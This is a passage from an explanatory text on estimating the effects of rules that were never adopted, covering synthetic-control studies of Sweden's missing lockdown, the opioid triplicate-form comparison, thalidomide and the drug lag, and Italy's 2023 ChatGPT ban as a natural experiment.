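P holds the main patterns from before and Q those from after. The result is zero if the later patterns are all combinations of the earlier ones. In practice, the test fails if more than a chosen share of the later patterns, such as 5 percent, lies outside those combinations. The calculation uses only the donors' records, so it cannot show whether U differs from all of them. With just two donors and two dissimilar earlier years, as in the example, the test always passes, because any pair of numbers is a combination of the two earlier pairs.

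Proposition 99, the standard case, fails the test. Its statistic was 1.64, against a limit of 0.15, while the Basque study passed with 0.01 against a limit of 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this failure may cast doubt on every method that predicts California's smoking from a weighted sum of other states. Their test used only cigarette sales and left out prices, beer consumption and the other characteristics. Failing it doesn't show that the estimate of 26 packs is wrong, but it does mean that smoking in the donor states followed different patterns after 1988 than before, even though none of them had adopted a large programme.

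Checking the method directly requires a setting where every outcome was observed. Agarwal and colleagues found one at an online retailer that had tried four prices (full price and discounts of 10, 30 and 50 percent) on each of 25 groups of customers, making 100 small experiments. They hid 50 of the results and used synthetic interventions to predict them from each group's results at full price and at one discount. For comparison, they also predicted each hidden result by averaging the visible results for groups given the same discount. In the median case, the squared error of synthetic interventions was at least 98 percent lower than that of the simple average.

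Outcomes are harder to predict for countries. In a second study, Agarwal and colleagues sorted 27 countries by how much people had reduced their movements early in the COVID-19 pandemic, then predicted each country's daily deaths from those of other countries in its category. The median reduction in squared error was 46 percent for countries with little change in movement, 80 percent for those with a moderate change and 8 percent for those with a severe one. These figures cover only the easier task of predicting deaths under the policy each country actually had, because nobody can check predictions for policies it did not have.

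### The lockdown that Sweden did not impose

In spring 2020, Sweden was almost alone in Europe in not ordering a lockdown. Its government banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to retirement homes, but otherwise mostly advised people to keep their distance and stay at home if they had symptoms. Because most of its neighbours did lock down, researchers could build a synthetic Sweden from data on countries that had locked down.

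At least five studies did this. *The lockdown effect* (Born, Dietrich and Müller, 2021) and *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* (Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo, 2022) used recorded infections and deaths. *The unseen toll* (Ege, Mellace and Menon, 2023) used excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the average for the same weeks in the previous five years. The other two are Cho (2020) and Conyon and Thomsen (2021). The Copenhagen economist Jonas Herby summarizes and criticizes all five in *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* (2026), and the figures below for Cho and for Conyon and Thomsen come from his summary.

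| Study | Donor countries | Record before the lockdown | Estimated effect of a lockdown | Comparison with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho | 30 | 25 days | 75% fewer infections; excess mortality lower by 25 percentage points | p = 0.097 |
| Born and colleagues | 13 | 13 days | 38% fewer deaths by September 1 (26% to 82% across specifications) | Sweden ranked first in placebo tests; no p-value given |
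| Conyon and Thomsen | 15 | 24 days | Sweden's death rate 160% to 200% above that of synthetic Sweden | None |
| Latour and colleagues | 11 | 15 days | 40% fewer deaths by May 17 | None |
| Ege and colleagues | 29 | About 20 weeks | About 3,420 fewer deaths | Placebo p near 0.17, by Herby's count |

All five studies conclude that a lockdown would have saved lives. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, because they cover the same country and months and draw on overlapping sets of donors. If something other than policy made Sweden's death toll that spring worse than those of Denmark, Norway and Finland, it would have biased all five estimates.

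The estimate by Born and colleagues depends heavily on the choice of donors. They counted days from when each country passed one recorded infection per million people, and used the first 13 days because no donor had locked down before then. They matched on infections over those days, total population, the share of people over 65 and the share living in cities. The resulting mixture of Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway and a little Spain implied 75 percent fewer infections and 48 percent fewer deaths.

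Recorded infections depend on how many people a country tests, so the paper also built a second composite by matching on deaths. This one was mostly Belgium, with some Portugal and Finland. It implied 27 percent fewer infections and 38 percent fewer deaths (3,573 instead of 5,795). The paper's summary therefore takes its 75 percent figure for infections from the first composite and its 38 percent figure for deaths from the second.

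Born and colleagues then removed the main donors one at a time. In the version matched on infections, the estimated reduction in deaths fell to 26 percent without the Netherlands and rose to 82 percent without Finland. Deaths fall in every version, but the size of the reduction varies enough to change how one would judge a lockdown.

Ege and colleagues used excess deaths to get a longer record, since countries counted deaths before the virus arrived. Their synthetic Sweden was 30 percent Norway, with smaller shares of Denmark, Lithuania, New Zealand, Belgium and Finland. The gap between the real and synthetic running totals averaged 33 deaths per 100,000 from late March to the end of September, or about 3,420 people. It peaked at about 4,411 around the end of June. A related method, which also weights the weeks before the lockdown, gave an estimate of 30 per 100,000, with a 95 percent interval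 from 5 to 55. That interval is about 500 to 5,700 deaths in a country of 10.3 million.

The studies also disagree about timing. Born and colleagues found no effect for three to four weeks. Latour and colleagues thought this delay came from Sweden's low testing rate, which rose later in the spring and made infections appear to grow. When they used the share of tests that came back positive instead, Sweden rose above its synthetic version after about a week. The estimated delay therefore depends on which statistic the analyst uses, and the difference between one week and four matters a great deal to a government deciding when to act.

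### What Swedes did without an order

A lockdown can prevent only the infections that people would not have avoided on their own. Born and colleagues used Google's phone-location data to compare Sweden with its synthetic version. Swedes travelled less, went to work and shops less often and spent more time at home, and these changes began before the date of the hypothetical lockdown. But people in the donor countries changed their habits more.

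The Swedish estimates differ from some earlier ones partly because their baseline includes the voluntary restraint that Swedes actually practised. Born and colleagues cite an influential study that credited government measures with reducing deaths by about 95 percent. That study attributed the whole slowdown in infections to policy, which amounts to assuming that, without policy, nobody becomes more careful as a disease spreads.

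The same behaviour affects the estimated costs. Sweden's annual growth was 0.61 percentage points lower in the first quarter of 2020 than in 2019, and 9.03 points lower in the second. In synthetic Sweden, it was 2.25 and 9.74 points lower. A lockdown would therefore have reduced annual growth by a further 1.64 points in the first quarter and 0.71 in the second, which Born and colleagues consider moderate, since most of the slowdown happened without one.

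These estimates apply to a case where one country changes its policy and the others keep theirs. Sweden's exports fell partly because its trading partners were in lockdown, and Swedes may have been more careful because they saw what neighbouring governments were doing. If no country had locked down, Sweden's deaths and lost output would probably both have been different. The calculation also leaves out social and psychological costs. Neither Born and colleagues nor Ege and colleagues claim that Sweden should have locked down.

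### Herby's four Swedens

Herby argues that the five studies attribute the effect of an early outbreak to a policy. Many people from Stockholm and other Swedish regions whose winter holiday fell in week 9 of 2020 went skiing in the Alps during an outbreak nobody had yet noticed, and brought the virus home. Few Swedes could get a test, so this difference between Sweden and the donors hardly appears in records from before the lockdowns.

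To test the idea, Herby split Sweden into four imaginary countries by holiday week and built a synthetic version of each, matching on death rates and other characteristics from mid-2016 to February 2020. None of the four locked down, so he reasons that if the missing lockdown caused the excess deaths, all four should show effects of similar size. He found a substantial effect in the week 9 regions but smaller ones in the other three, where the estimates had turned negative by the end of the summer.

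This is good evidence that the national estimate depends heavily on Stockholm and its surroundings. It is weaker evidence that a lockdown would have done nothing, because a lockdown should save more lives where more people are infected. The table combines population and COVID-19 deaths from *Don’t Jump to Faulty Conclusions* (Herby 2024), the longer paper behind the critique, with the number of deaths a lockdown would have averted if it had cut deaths by 38 percent everywhere.

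| Holiday week | Population (millions) | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 by mid-2020 | 38 percent of those deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 2.10 | 44 | 17 |
| **8** | 3.79 | 35 | 13 |
| **9** | 3.59 | 79 | 30 |
| **10** | 0.90 | 30 | 11 |

So a policy with the same percentage effect everywhere would avert more than twice as many deaths per person in the week 9 regions as in regions with holidays in week 8 or 10. In the 2024 paper, Herby's short-run estimate was by far the largest for week 9, about the same for week 7 as for Sweden as a whole, and very small for weeks 8 and 10. These estimates vary more than the figures in the last column, but the largest effects are in the same regions. He accepts that his result doesn't rule out a benefit from a lockdown in the Stockholm region. This is a large concession, because the week 9 regions had about half of Sweden's COVID-19 deaths in that period.

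Herby's own estimate for the whole country is also close to the ones he criticizes. Using death rates since 2016 and 36 donors, he estimated that Sweden had about 18 more deaths per 100,000 by mid-2020, or about 1,900 in total, than it would have had with a lockdown. Born and colleagues' two death counts differ by 2,222. The disagreement is mainly about whether the lack of a lockdown caused the gap, and whether a gap of that size is unusual.

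On the second point, Herby has a strong case against Ege and colleagues, who wrote that chance was unlikely to explain their result. At the end of their study period, at least 4 of the 29 donors had placebo gaps as large as Sweden's. Counting Sweden, that is 5 out of 30, a p-value of about 0.17. Such a result is compatible with a real effect but would also occur fairly often without one. The interval from 5 to 55 per 100,000 does exclude zero, so whether chance is a likely explanation depends on the method and on when the gap is measured.

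Herby is less fair to Born and colleagues, whom he lists among the studies with no placebo comparison, although they ran one. Sweden's prediction error grew more, relative to the earlier fit, than any donor's did. With 13 donors, however, even ranking first gives a p-value of no less than 0.07.

He also objects that some of the effects appear too soon. People who die from the infection do so 26 days after catching it on average, and very few die in the first week, so a lockdown could not have much effect on deaths within 14 days. In the study by Ege and colleagues, the real and reconstructed Swedens diverge immediately. But their main version measures the effect from late March, and Norway, Denmark, Finland and Belgium had locked down between March 13 and 18, so part of the delay had already passed. Latour and colleagues moved the starting date for deaths back by 18 days, and their finding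 of an effect within a week rests mainly on test results.

Herby ends by inviting the researchers to respond. The contents page of that issue of Econ Journal Watch (2026) lists a reply to another critique but none to his.

### How short records mislead

The invented example shows why 13 days is so little. Add a third adopter, C, which had 10 deaths per 100,000 in year 1, 12 in year 2 and 12 under the rule in year 3. C alone and the mixture of A and B both match U perfectly in the first two years. If C is the right comparison, the rule would have averted 1 death per 100,000 instead of 4. Any blend of C with that mixture fits just as well, so the data are consistent with every answer from 1 to 4. If another year of records showed that U had 9 deaths and C had 6, the analyst could discard C.

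Born and colleagues weighted a pool of 13 countries to match 16 figures. Many of those figures were daily infection counts on a rising curve, so each day added little information to the day before. Removing one donor country then shifts the weights to others that fit almost as well but whose epidemics took a different course that spring, so the estimate can range from 26 to 82 percent.

With so few days, small differences in dates also matter more. Denmark closed libraries and leisure centres by March 13, schools by March 16 and restaurants by March 18, and any of these could count as the start of its lockdown. That five-day range is more than a third of a 13-day record, though it would matter little in a study of annual cigarette sales.

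Lining countries up by the day they passed an infection threshold creates another problem, because people in countries that reached it later had already seen what happened in Italy. They may therefore have started taking precautions at an earlier stage of their own outbreak. The composite can then match Sweden's infections but not how frightened people in Sweden were.

A longer record does not help if it lacks the relevant events. Herby rightly objects that excess deaths in the winter before the pandemic are a poor guide to how fast a new virus would spread. For example, the synthetic Sweden built by Ege and colleagues was about 17 percent New Zealand, a remote island country that closed its borders in March 2020. But the objection applies equally to Herby's own data. His death rates go back to 2016, and almost none of those weeks include any COVID-19. They can be used to identify countries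 with similar winters and similarly old populations, but not countries where the virus was circulating in late February.

Herby's results are unstable too. When he started the record in 2011 instead of 2016, the short-run effect of a lockdown almost vanished. When he extended the period afterwards, a lockdown appeared to increase deaths rather than reduce them, by more than 25 per 100,000 people by mid-2021 and about 260 by mid-2023, or more than 25,000 deaths in total. The last figure passes the usual 5 percent threshold in a placebo test, yet it's hard to believe that a few weeks of restrictions in 2020 would have killed several times as many people as Sweden lost in the whole first wave. Over three years, many other things could have made deaths in Sweden differ from those in a mixture of the Netherlands, Canada, Finland and Denmark.

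The truck speed cap would be a more promising subject. Crash records cover decades, including recessions and fuel price jumps that affected freight and car traffic by different amounts. Weights fitted to those years might reproduce the share of a state's crash deaths that involve trucks, the trait that matters most under the cap. No country had a comparable record for the virus in March 2020.

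## Comparing jurisdictions that regulated with jurisdictions that did not

Unlike a synthetic control, which has to resemble the place it stands for, difference-in-differences can compare groups of places that start at different levels, as long as their trends are parallel. Economists have used this method to estimate how many people died because most American states lacked a particular prescription form.

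### Four death rates

When Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in January 1996, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) had "triplicate" programmes. Doctors there had to use a state-issued form with three copies to prescribe any Schedule II drug, a class that includes many opioids. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept a copy, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregularities. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) compared overdose deaths in these states with deaths in the rest of the country.

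| Drug overdose deaths per 100,000 a year | 1991–1995 | 1996–2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States without the form** | 3.89 | 5.46 | +1.57 |
| **States with the form** | 5.66 | 5.94 | +0.28 |
| **Difference** | | | **1.29** |

Three of the four rates come from death records, and the regression implies the fourth, 5.94. Deaths per 100,000 rose by 1.57 in the states without the form and by 0.28 in the states with it, so the estimated effect of not having the form is the difference, 1.29. If the states without the form had used it, they would have had about 3.89 + 0.28 = 4.17 deaths per 100,000. Their actual rate was 31 percent higher. Comparing the two groups only in the later years would make the form look harmful, because the states that had it also had more deaths. Looking only at the states without the form would attribute their whole rise to its absence.

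Unlike most such studies, this one estimates what would have happened in the non-adopting states if they had used the form. OxyContin's arrival hit those states hardest, and the study assumes that with the form they would have seen the same small change as the adopting states. The result is an effect on the untreated, which here means the harm those states suffered because they had not enacted the rule. The estimate is valid only if the form would have held back OxyContin in Ohio as well as it did in Texas.

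### Why Purdue stayed away

Alpert and colleagues obtained Purdue's launch plan, focus group reports and budgets from lawsuits and state investigations. Doctors in triplicate states told Purdue's researchers that the forms were a nuisance and that they did not want the government questioning how they treated pain. Only a few said they would ever prescribe OxyContin. The researchers advised that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states", because the few prescriptions in triplicate states would probably not justify a separate marketing effort.

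No surviving figures show how Purdue divided its early marketing among the states. The closest evidence comes from 2013 to 2016, when drug companies had to report their payments to doctors. Spending per person on meals, travel and gifts connected with OxyContin was 44 to 71 percent higher in the non-triplicate states, even though the last triplicate programme had ended in 2004. Purdue had told its sales force to focus on doctors who already prescribed the most, which would have preserved the original marketing pattern.

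Sales records are consistent with the documents. In 2000, distributors delivered over 60 percent less OxyContin per person in the triplicate states than in the others (0.43 standard doses compared with 1.14). Deliveries of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms mostly did not cover, were nearly identical in the two groups. If people in the triplicate states had wanted fewer opioids, hydrocodone should have sold less there too.

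Indiana and Michigan help to separate the effects of the marketing from those of the paperwork. Both ended their triplicate programmes in 1994, and their doctors still prescribed little oxycodone, the active ingredient in OxyContin, in 1995. After OxyContin's launch, overdose deaths in the two states followed almost the same path as in states that had never used the triplicate form. A habit of cautious prescribing therefore did not protect them, though two states are weak evidence.

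### Parallel trends

Nobody can check the parallel-trends assumption for the years after 1996, but an analyst can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. The usual tool is an *event study*, a regression that estimates a separate gap for each year:

yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + Σₖ βₖ × (no form)ₛ × (t = k) + εₛₜ

Here yₛₜ is the overdose death rate in state s and year t, αₛ captures permanent differences between states, γₜ captures anything that affects all states in a given year, and εₛₜ is noise. Each βₖ measures how much further apart the two groups were in year k than in 1995. An event-study plot shows the βₖ in order of year. If the trends were parallel, the points before the event should lie near zero. A slope or a jump among those points suggests that the trends were not parallel.

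In this case the points from 1983 to 1995 lie close to zero. The gap then grows to 0.28 deaths per 100,000 in 1997, 2.20 in 2002 and 11.32 in 2017. The slow start makes sense because sales took years to build up and addiction usually takes years to kill.

From 1996 to 2017, the non-triplicate states averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year, 6.98 of them involving opioids. Alpert and colleagues estimate that if those states had been triplicate states at the launch, their annual rates would have been lower by 4.21 for all overdose deaths (34 percent) and 3.16 for opioid deaths (45 percent).

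These percentages, which measure changes from 1995 alone, are less certain than the direction of the effect. With the 1991–1995 average as the baseline, the paper's estimates imply a reduction of about 39 percent in all overdose deaths, but only about 29 percent after adjustment for population size, age, ethnicity and education. For opioid deaths, the figures are about 48 and 31 percent.

The estimate also leaves out the pain that OxyContin relieved, which Alpert and colleagues did not try to value. In 2001, about 42 percent of California's doctors had not requested the forms and so could not prescribe Schedule II opioids at all. That helps explain why the programme kept OxyContin out, but it also means some patients in severe pain probably went without a drug that would have helped them.

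### Heroin, fentanyl and the critics

About half of the estimated excess deaths occurred from 2011 to 2017, when heroin and then fentanyl accounted for most of the growing gap. In 2010, Purdue had replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and many people who misused the old pills switched to heroin. Powell and Pacula found that deaths involving fentanyl later grew faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been high before the change. If OxyContin misuse led to the later deaths in this way, they belong in the estimate. Powell also worked on the triplicate study, so the two findings are not fully independent.

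*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021), which compares metropolitan areas outside Florida, gives less clear evidence. After the reformulation, heroin deaths rose by an extra 0.7 per 100,000 (standard error 0.2) in areas with high oxycodone use. The extra rise in areas with high OxyContin use was 0.3 (standard error 0.2), which is hard to distinguish from zero. This suggests that oxycodone from other companies mattered at least as much. Purdue's marketing may have encouraged doctors to prescribe those products too, as Alpert and colleagues believe, but OxyContin's own contribution is then hard to isolate.

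Geography could also have widened the gap, because fentanyl spread through the eastern United States first and became widespread in California mostly after 2017. But the adjusted estimate for 2011–2017 fell only slightly, from 5.2 to 4.7 deaths per 100,000, when Alpert and colleagues compared states within the same census region.

The economist Robert Kaestner makes the most direct criticism in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined* (2023), calling the triplicate evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role in the epidemic. He accepts that the drug probably accounts for some of the deaths, but only as part of a broad increase in all prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012.

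Kaestner's objection applies most strongly to a different figure in the study, the claim that OxyContin explains 79 percent of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996. Alpert and colleagues divided each year's gap in deaths by the gap in OxyContin supply in 2000 (0.71 doses per person) and multiplied by the national supply (0.92). This extrapolates to a country without OxyContin, a condition no state experienced. It assumes that deaths rise in proportion to supply and that rival companies would not have replaced OxyContin's sales with their own. The 34 percent figure does not depend on this extrapolation, and a general rise in opioid prescribing does not easily explain a gap that appears for oxycodone but not for hydrocodone.

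### Thalidomide and the drug lag

Two famous comparisons of countries' rules for approving new medicines support opposite conclusions. The first concerns thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. About 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs and other injuries after their mothers took it in early pregnancy. In the United States the number was 17. American law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application from September 1960, kept asking for better evidence, partly because she was worried about nerve damage. The link to birth defects became public in November 1961, before she had approved the drug.

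Estimates of how many American children the FDA's delay in approving thalidomide spared depend on the comparison country. West Germany had about 2,800 surviving victims from roughly 3.8 million births over four years. At the same rate, the 4.2 million American births of a single year would have included about 3,000 surviving victims. Canada, where the company that had applied to the FDA sold thalidomide for about a year, had a little over 100 surviving victims from some 475,000 births, which implies about 1,000 in the United States. Canada is probably the better comparison because many Germans bought the drug without a prescription.

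Canada also required companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug, but its officials allowed thalidomide to be sold. This further weakens the case for crediting the law alone for the American outcome, which also depended on the particular reviewer who applied it.

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and by ending automatic approval when the FDA did not object to an application in time. In *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared when new drugs reached patients in the two countries between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States, and those that reached both countries more often reached Britain first. The American delay became known as the *drug lag*.

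The economist Sam Peltzman compared the United States with its own past rather than with another country. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he modeled the number of new drugs introduced each year before the 1962 law, based mainly on market size, and used the model to predict how many would have been introduced afterward without it. The prediction was about 40 a year, but companies introduced about 16. He also tested whether the law had kept out useless drugs, in which case newer drugs should have held their sales better than earlier ones had. He found no such improvement, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

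Critics disputed both halves of this calculation. The economists McGuire, Nelson and Spavins replied in 1975 that sales are a poor test of whether a drug works, since doctors may keep prescribing a useless one. FDA officials argued that most of the missing drugs were minor variants of existing ones. The number of new drugs had also been falling before 1962, which a forecast based on market size would not reflect.

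A foreign comparison can help separate a regulation's effect from other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), measured new drugs per dollar of research. Over the 1960s this fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have followed the British path, much of its decline had other causes, but by the end of the decade the 1962 law had still left it about half as productive as it would have been.

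Neither comparison counts everything. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s after they damaged some patients' eyes and blinded a few. Other drugs of the same type later proved to save lives after heart attacks without that side effect. The delay in the United States therefore led to deaths but also prevented injuries, and counting the missing drugs does not measure either effect.

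### Places choose their rules

Governments often act after something has gone wrong. Suppose a state normally has 10 deaths per 100,000 a year from some hazard, has 14 in one bad year, and passes a rule. The next year the rate returns to 10, as it would have anyway, while other states stay at 10 throughout. An analyst who uses the bad year as the baseline will conclude that the rule averted 4 deaths per 100,000. Anyone who applies that estimate to the other states will wrongly conclude that the rule would prevent 4 deaths per 100,000 a year there too.

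When a place adopts a rule after a bad year, an event study shows a spike just before adoption. An analyst can leave out the bad year and use a longer baseline, or look for rules that places adopted for reasons unconnected with the later outcome. The triplicate programmes are useful here because the five states introduced them between 1939 and 1982, long before OxyContin came on the market.

But states that regulated for reasons long past can still differ from those that did not. Before 1996 the triplicate states had more than twice as many opioid deaths per person as the rest, and they were larger and more heavily Hispanic. Suicides were already rising in the other states relative to the triplicate states, and continued to do so. Alpert and colleagues point out that this trend shows no break when OxyContin arrived, but the two groups were still diverging on an outcome closely related to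 overdoses.

They therefore tested whether their result would hold under different amounts of drift. All three period estimates remain distinguishable from zero if the annual drift between the groups changes by up to 0.015 deaths per 100,000 from one year to the next. If the drift grew by that much every year after 1995, it would account for about 3.8 of the 11.3 deaths per 100,000 in the 2017 gap. That is a fairly generous allowance, though a larger drift could still overturn the result.

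### Effects that cross borders

A *spillover*, an effect of one place's rule on outcomes in another, can make a comparison understate or overstate the rule's effect. When people carry pills from a state without the form into a state with it, deaths rise in the second state, and the comparison understates the form's effect. The comparison overstates it if a company responds to the form by moving its marketing to a state without one.

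Suppose a company makes 100 sales visits across two equal states, and each visit eventually leads to one death. The state with the form gets 30 visits and the other gets 70, so the comparison suggests that the form would save 40 lives in the second state. But if that state adopts the form and the company still makes 100 visits, each state gets 50. The second state then has 20 fewer deaths and the first has 20 more, so the national total doesn't change. The estimate of 40 is right only if the company makes 40 fewer visits overall.

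Purdue's documents suggest that it would have given up many of them. Its researchers asked whether a separate marketing effort in the triplicate states would pay for itself, not where to place a fixed number of sales representatives. The sales force also grew from 318 people in 1996 to 1,067 in 2002, so its size evidently depended on expected sales. If all fifty states had required the form, Purdue might have run a much smaller campaign or worked harder to win over reluctant doctors. It might also have fought the rule, since its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 to influence opioid regulation in the triplicate states. The 34 percent estimate holds Purdue's strategy fixed, so it is a better guide to the effect of adding one state than to the effect of a national rule.

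Researchers can look for spillovers by checking whether outcomes near a border differ from those further inside a state, or whether a place's outcomes change when a neighbour changes its rule. Alpert and colleagues found no jump in OxyContin prescriptions when the triplicate states repealed their programmes. This suggests that Purdue did not quickly increase its marketing there, but doctors knew more about the drug's dangers by then, so the finding is weak evidence of where the company would have marketed it in 1996.

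Countries also affect one another. Thalidomide led Britain to set up its own committee to review new drugs, which began work in 1964. Because Britain was regulating drugs too, comparing it with the United States could understate the cost of American regulation.

### Too few places

The standard formulas for uncertainty assume many independent places on each side of the comparison. When one side has only five states, the formulas give intervals that are too narrow. Alpert and colleagues used a method designed for few groups, which widened the 95 percent interval for 1996–2000 from 0.59–1.99 deaths per 100,000 to 0.42–2.45.

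They also ran placebo tests, picking five non-triplicate states at random and treating them as if they had required the form. In 10,000 draws, no group showed overdose growth as far below the rest as the real triplicate states did in any of the three periods. When groups that diverged just as far upwards are also counted, the chance of a gap that large is about 4 percent for 1996–2000, 0.7 percent for 2001–2010 and 4 percent for 2011–2017. For opioid deaths alone, the chances are 16, 5 and 9 percent. Adjusting for how noisy each estimate is gives stronger results for the two later periods, with chances below 1 percent.

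Placebo tests can't rule out that the five states have something else in common. Four of them are among the largest in the country, so anything that slowed overdose deaths in big states after 1996 would look like an effect of the form. Alpert and colleagues compared those four with Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan, the largest states without the form, and the estimated effects grew. Dropping any one state from the full comparison did not change the conclusion.

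Another remedy is to use variation within states. *Republican Support and Economic Hardship* (Arteaga and Barone, 2025) relies on the fact that Purdue first marketed OxyContin for cancer pain, then expanded in the same areas to other kinds of pain. It compares local labour markets, of which the United States has 720, by their cancer death rates in 1996. Where that rate was one standard deviation higher, doctors were prescribing 0.75 more opioid doses per person by 2012, an increase equal to about half the earlier average. By 2017, deaths from all drugs had risen there by an extra 40 percent of their level before the epidemic. Cancer deaths in 1976 did not predict opioid deaths between 1982 and 1994, so areas with more cancer do not seem to have already been on course for more opioid deaths.

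This supports the claim that marketing caused deaths, without relying on the five states. It does not show how many deaths a triplicate form would have prevented. Even this kind of check is hard to find for new medicines, because one agency usually decides for a whole country.

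## Using bans, exemptions and other natural experiments

Even when one agency sets the rules for a whole country, gaps and interruptions in those rules can allow a comparison. For example, a regulator may suspend a product for a month or exempt one industry from a ban that covers all the others. Such an event is a *natural experiment* if it exposes some people or places to a policy nearly at random, which in practice means for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied.

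An analyst can use a ban, exemption or similar event if it meets three conditions. It should be sudden, because people who see a ban coming will stock up or switch early, which distorts the figures from just before it. The outcome being studied must not have prompted the event, as happens when a government adopts a rule after a bad year. There must be a comparison group that the event did not affect and whose outcomes would have followed a trend similar to the affected group's if the event had not happened.

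Short bans, exemptions, size thresholds and court reversals are especially useful for studying rules that were never enacted. Researchers can use a short ban to estimate some of the losses a longer one would cause, including what people lose by doing without a product, which normally goes unseen. An exemption leaves in place a harm that the general rule removed elsewhere. If the exempt industry later stops causing that harm, the improvement shows how much harm a rule without the exemption would have prevented.

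A size threshold lets an analyst compare cases just above and just below it. The American speed cap would have applied to trucks rated above 26,000 pounds, so comparing crashes of trucks rated at 25,000 and 27,000 pounds could have shown its effect, unless manufacturers had started building more trucks just under the limit. Finally, a court may strike down a rule because the agency skipped a procedural step, a reason unrelated to how well the rule worked. But companies usually know about the lawsuit, and if they put off complying until the court decides, outcomes will look much the same with and without the rule.

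### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority then concluded that the service violated privacy law and ordered its maker, OpenAI, to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI cut off access from Italy on March 31. It restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training.

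Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* why Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a good natural experiment. The authority acted without warning, and it did so to protect privacy, not because of ChatGPT's economic effects. Many Italians were already using the chatbot, and people elsewhere in Europe could keep using it. The ban therefore gives some idea of the costs a country such as France avoided by not banning it.

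*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that early adopters of a tool may be more skilled or motivated than others, so their better results may have little to do with the tool. Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT also avoids this problem, because it took the tool away from everyone in the country at once.

Bonabi and colleagues studied programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky had done the same within weeks of the ban, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). A year later, they replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bertomeu and colleagues studied share prices instead. All four papers use difference-in-differences, but their results differ widely.

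| Study | Sample | Comparison countries | Period | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Over 8,000 GitHub users | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Output down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Over 36,000 GitHub users | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant change in output overall; up about 10% for two days among less experienced users |
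| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 GitHub users | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Output down 6.4%; down 15.2% among novices |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | 228 Italian firms and 228 similar firms abroad | Rest of the EU, United Kingdom | Four weeks | Shares of exposed firms down about 9% relative to others |

### What the 50 percent measured

The first figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a typical day, about 2.4 percent of the users who listed an employer or other organisation published one. The ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points, or roughly one fewer release a day for every 80 such users. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in these users' total activity or in two broader measures of output, and none at all among users who listed no organisation. The effect on releases disappeared after two working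 days.

The second paper measures whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. The only significant change for Italians as a whole was that they closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other problems. But people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more likely to do productive work, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these users had been losing more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than its help saved. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. They also acknowledge that the chatbot may have been a distraction.

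*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey-based study of chatbot use in Italy, still cites the 2023 paper for a significant drop in coding productivity, although that paper's authors had replaced it 18 months earlier.

### Opposite results for beginners

Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to change other people's code. By this measure, Italian output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 10 percent. The loss was concentrated among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. In their second paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that output rose among similar users.

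Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window. That can't be the main reason, because they estimate a fall of 8.7 percent in the first week alone, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The choice of outcome doesn't obviously explain it either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they count a user's actions instead of measuring whether the user did anything.

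The studies also differ in other ways. Bonabi and colleagues dropped people who were inactive throughout the 16 weeks and matched the Italians with similar users abroad. They defined novices as the newest quarter of users, while Kreitmeir and Raschky split their sample in half. The two teams also used different comparison countries, and only Bonabi and colleagues included Good Friday and the weekend after the ban. Applying each team's definitions to the other's data would show which of these differences matter. It is still unclear whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners.

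The 6.4 percent figure also depends on the baseline. Relative to the other countries, Italian output was about 6 percent higher in the first two weeks of February than in the last week before the ban. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is about as large as the estimated effect. Averaging the paper's weekly estimates gives a fall of 6.4 percent if the baseline is all eight weeks before the ban, and about 4 percent if it is only the last four.

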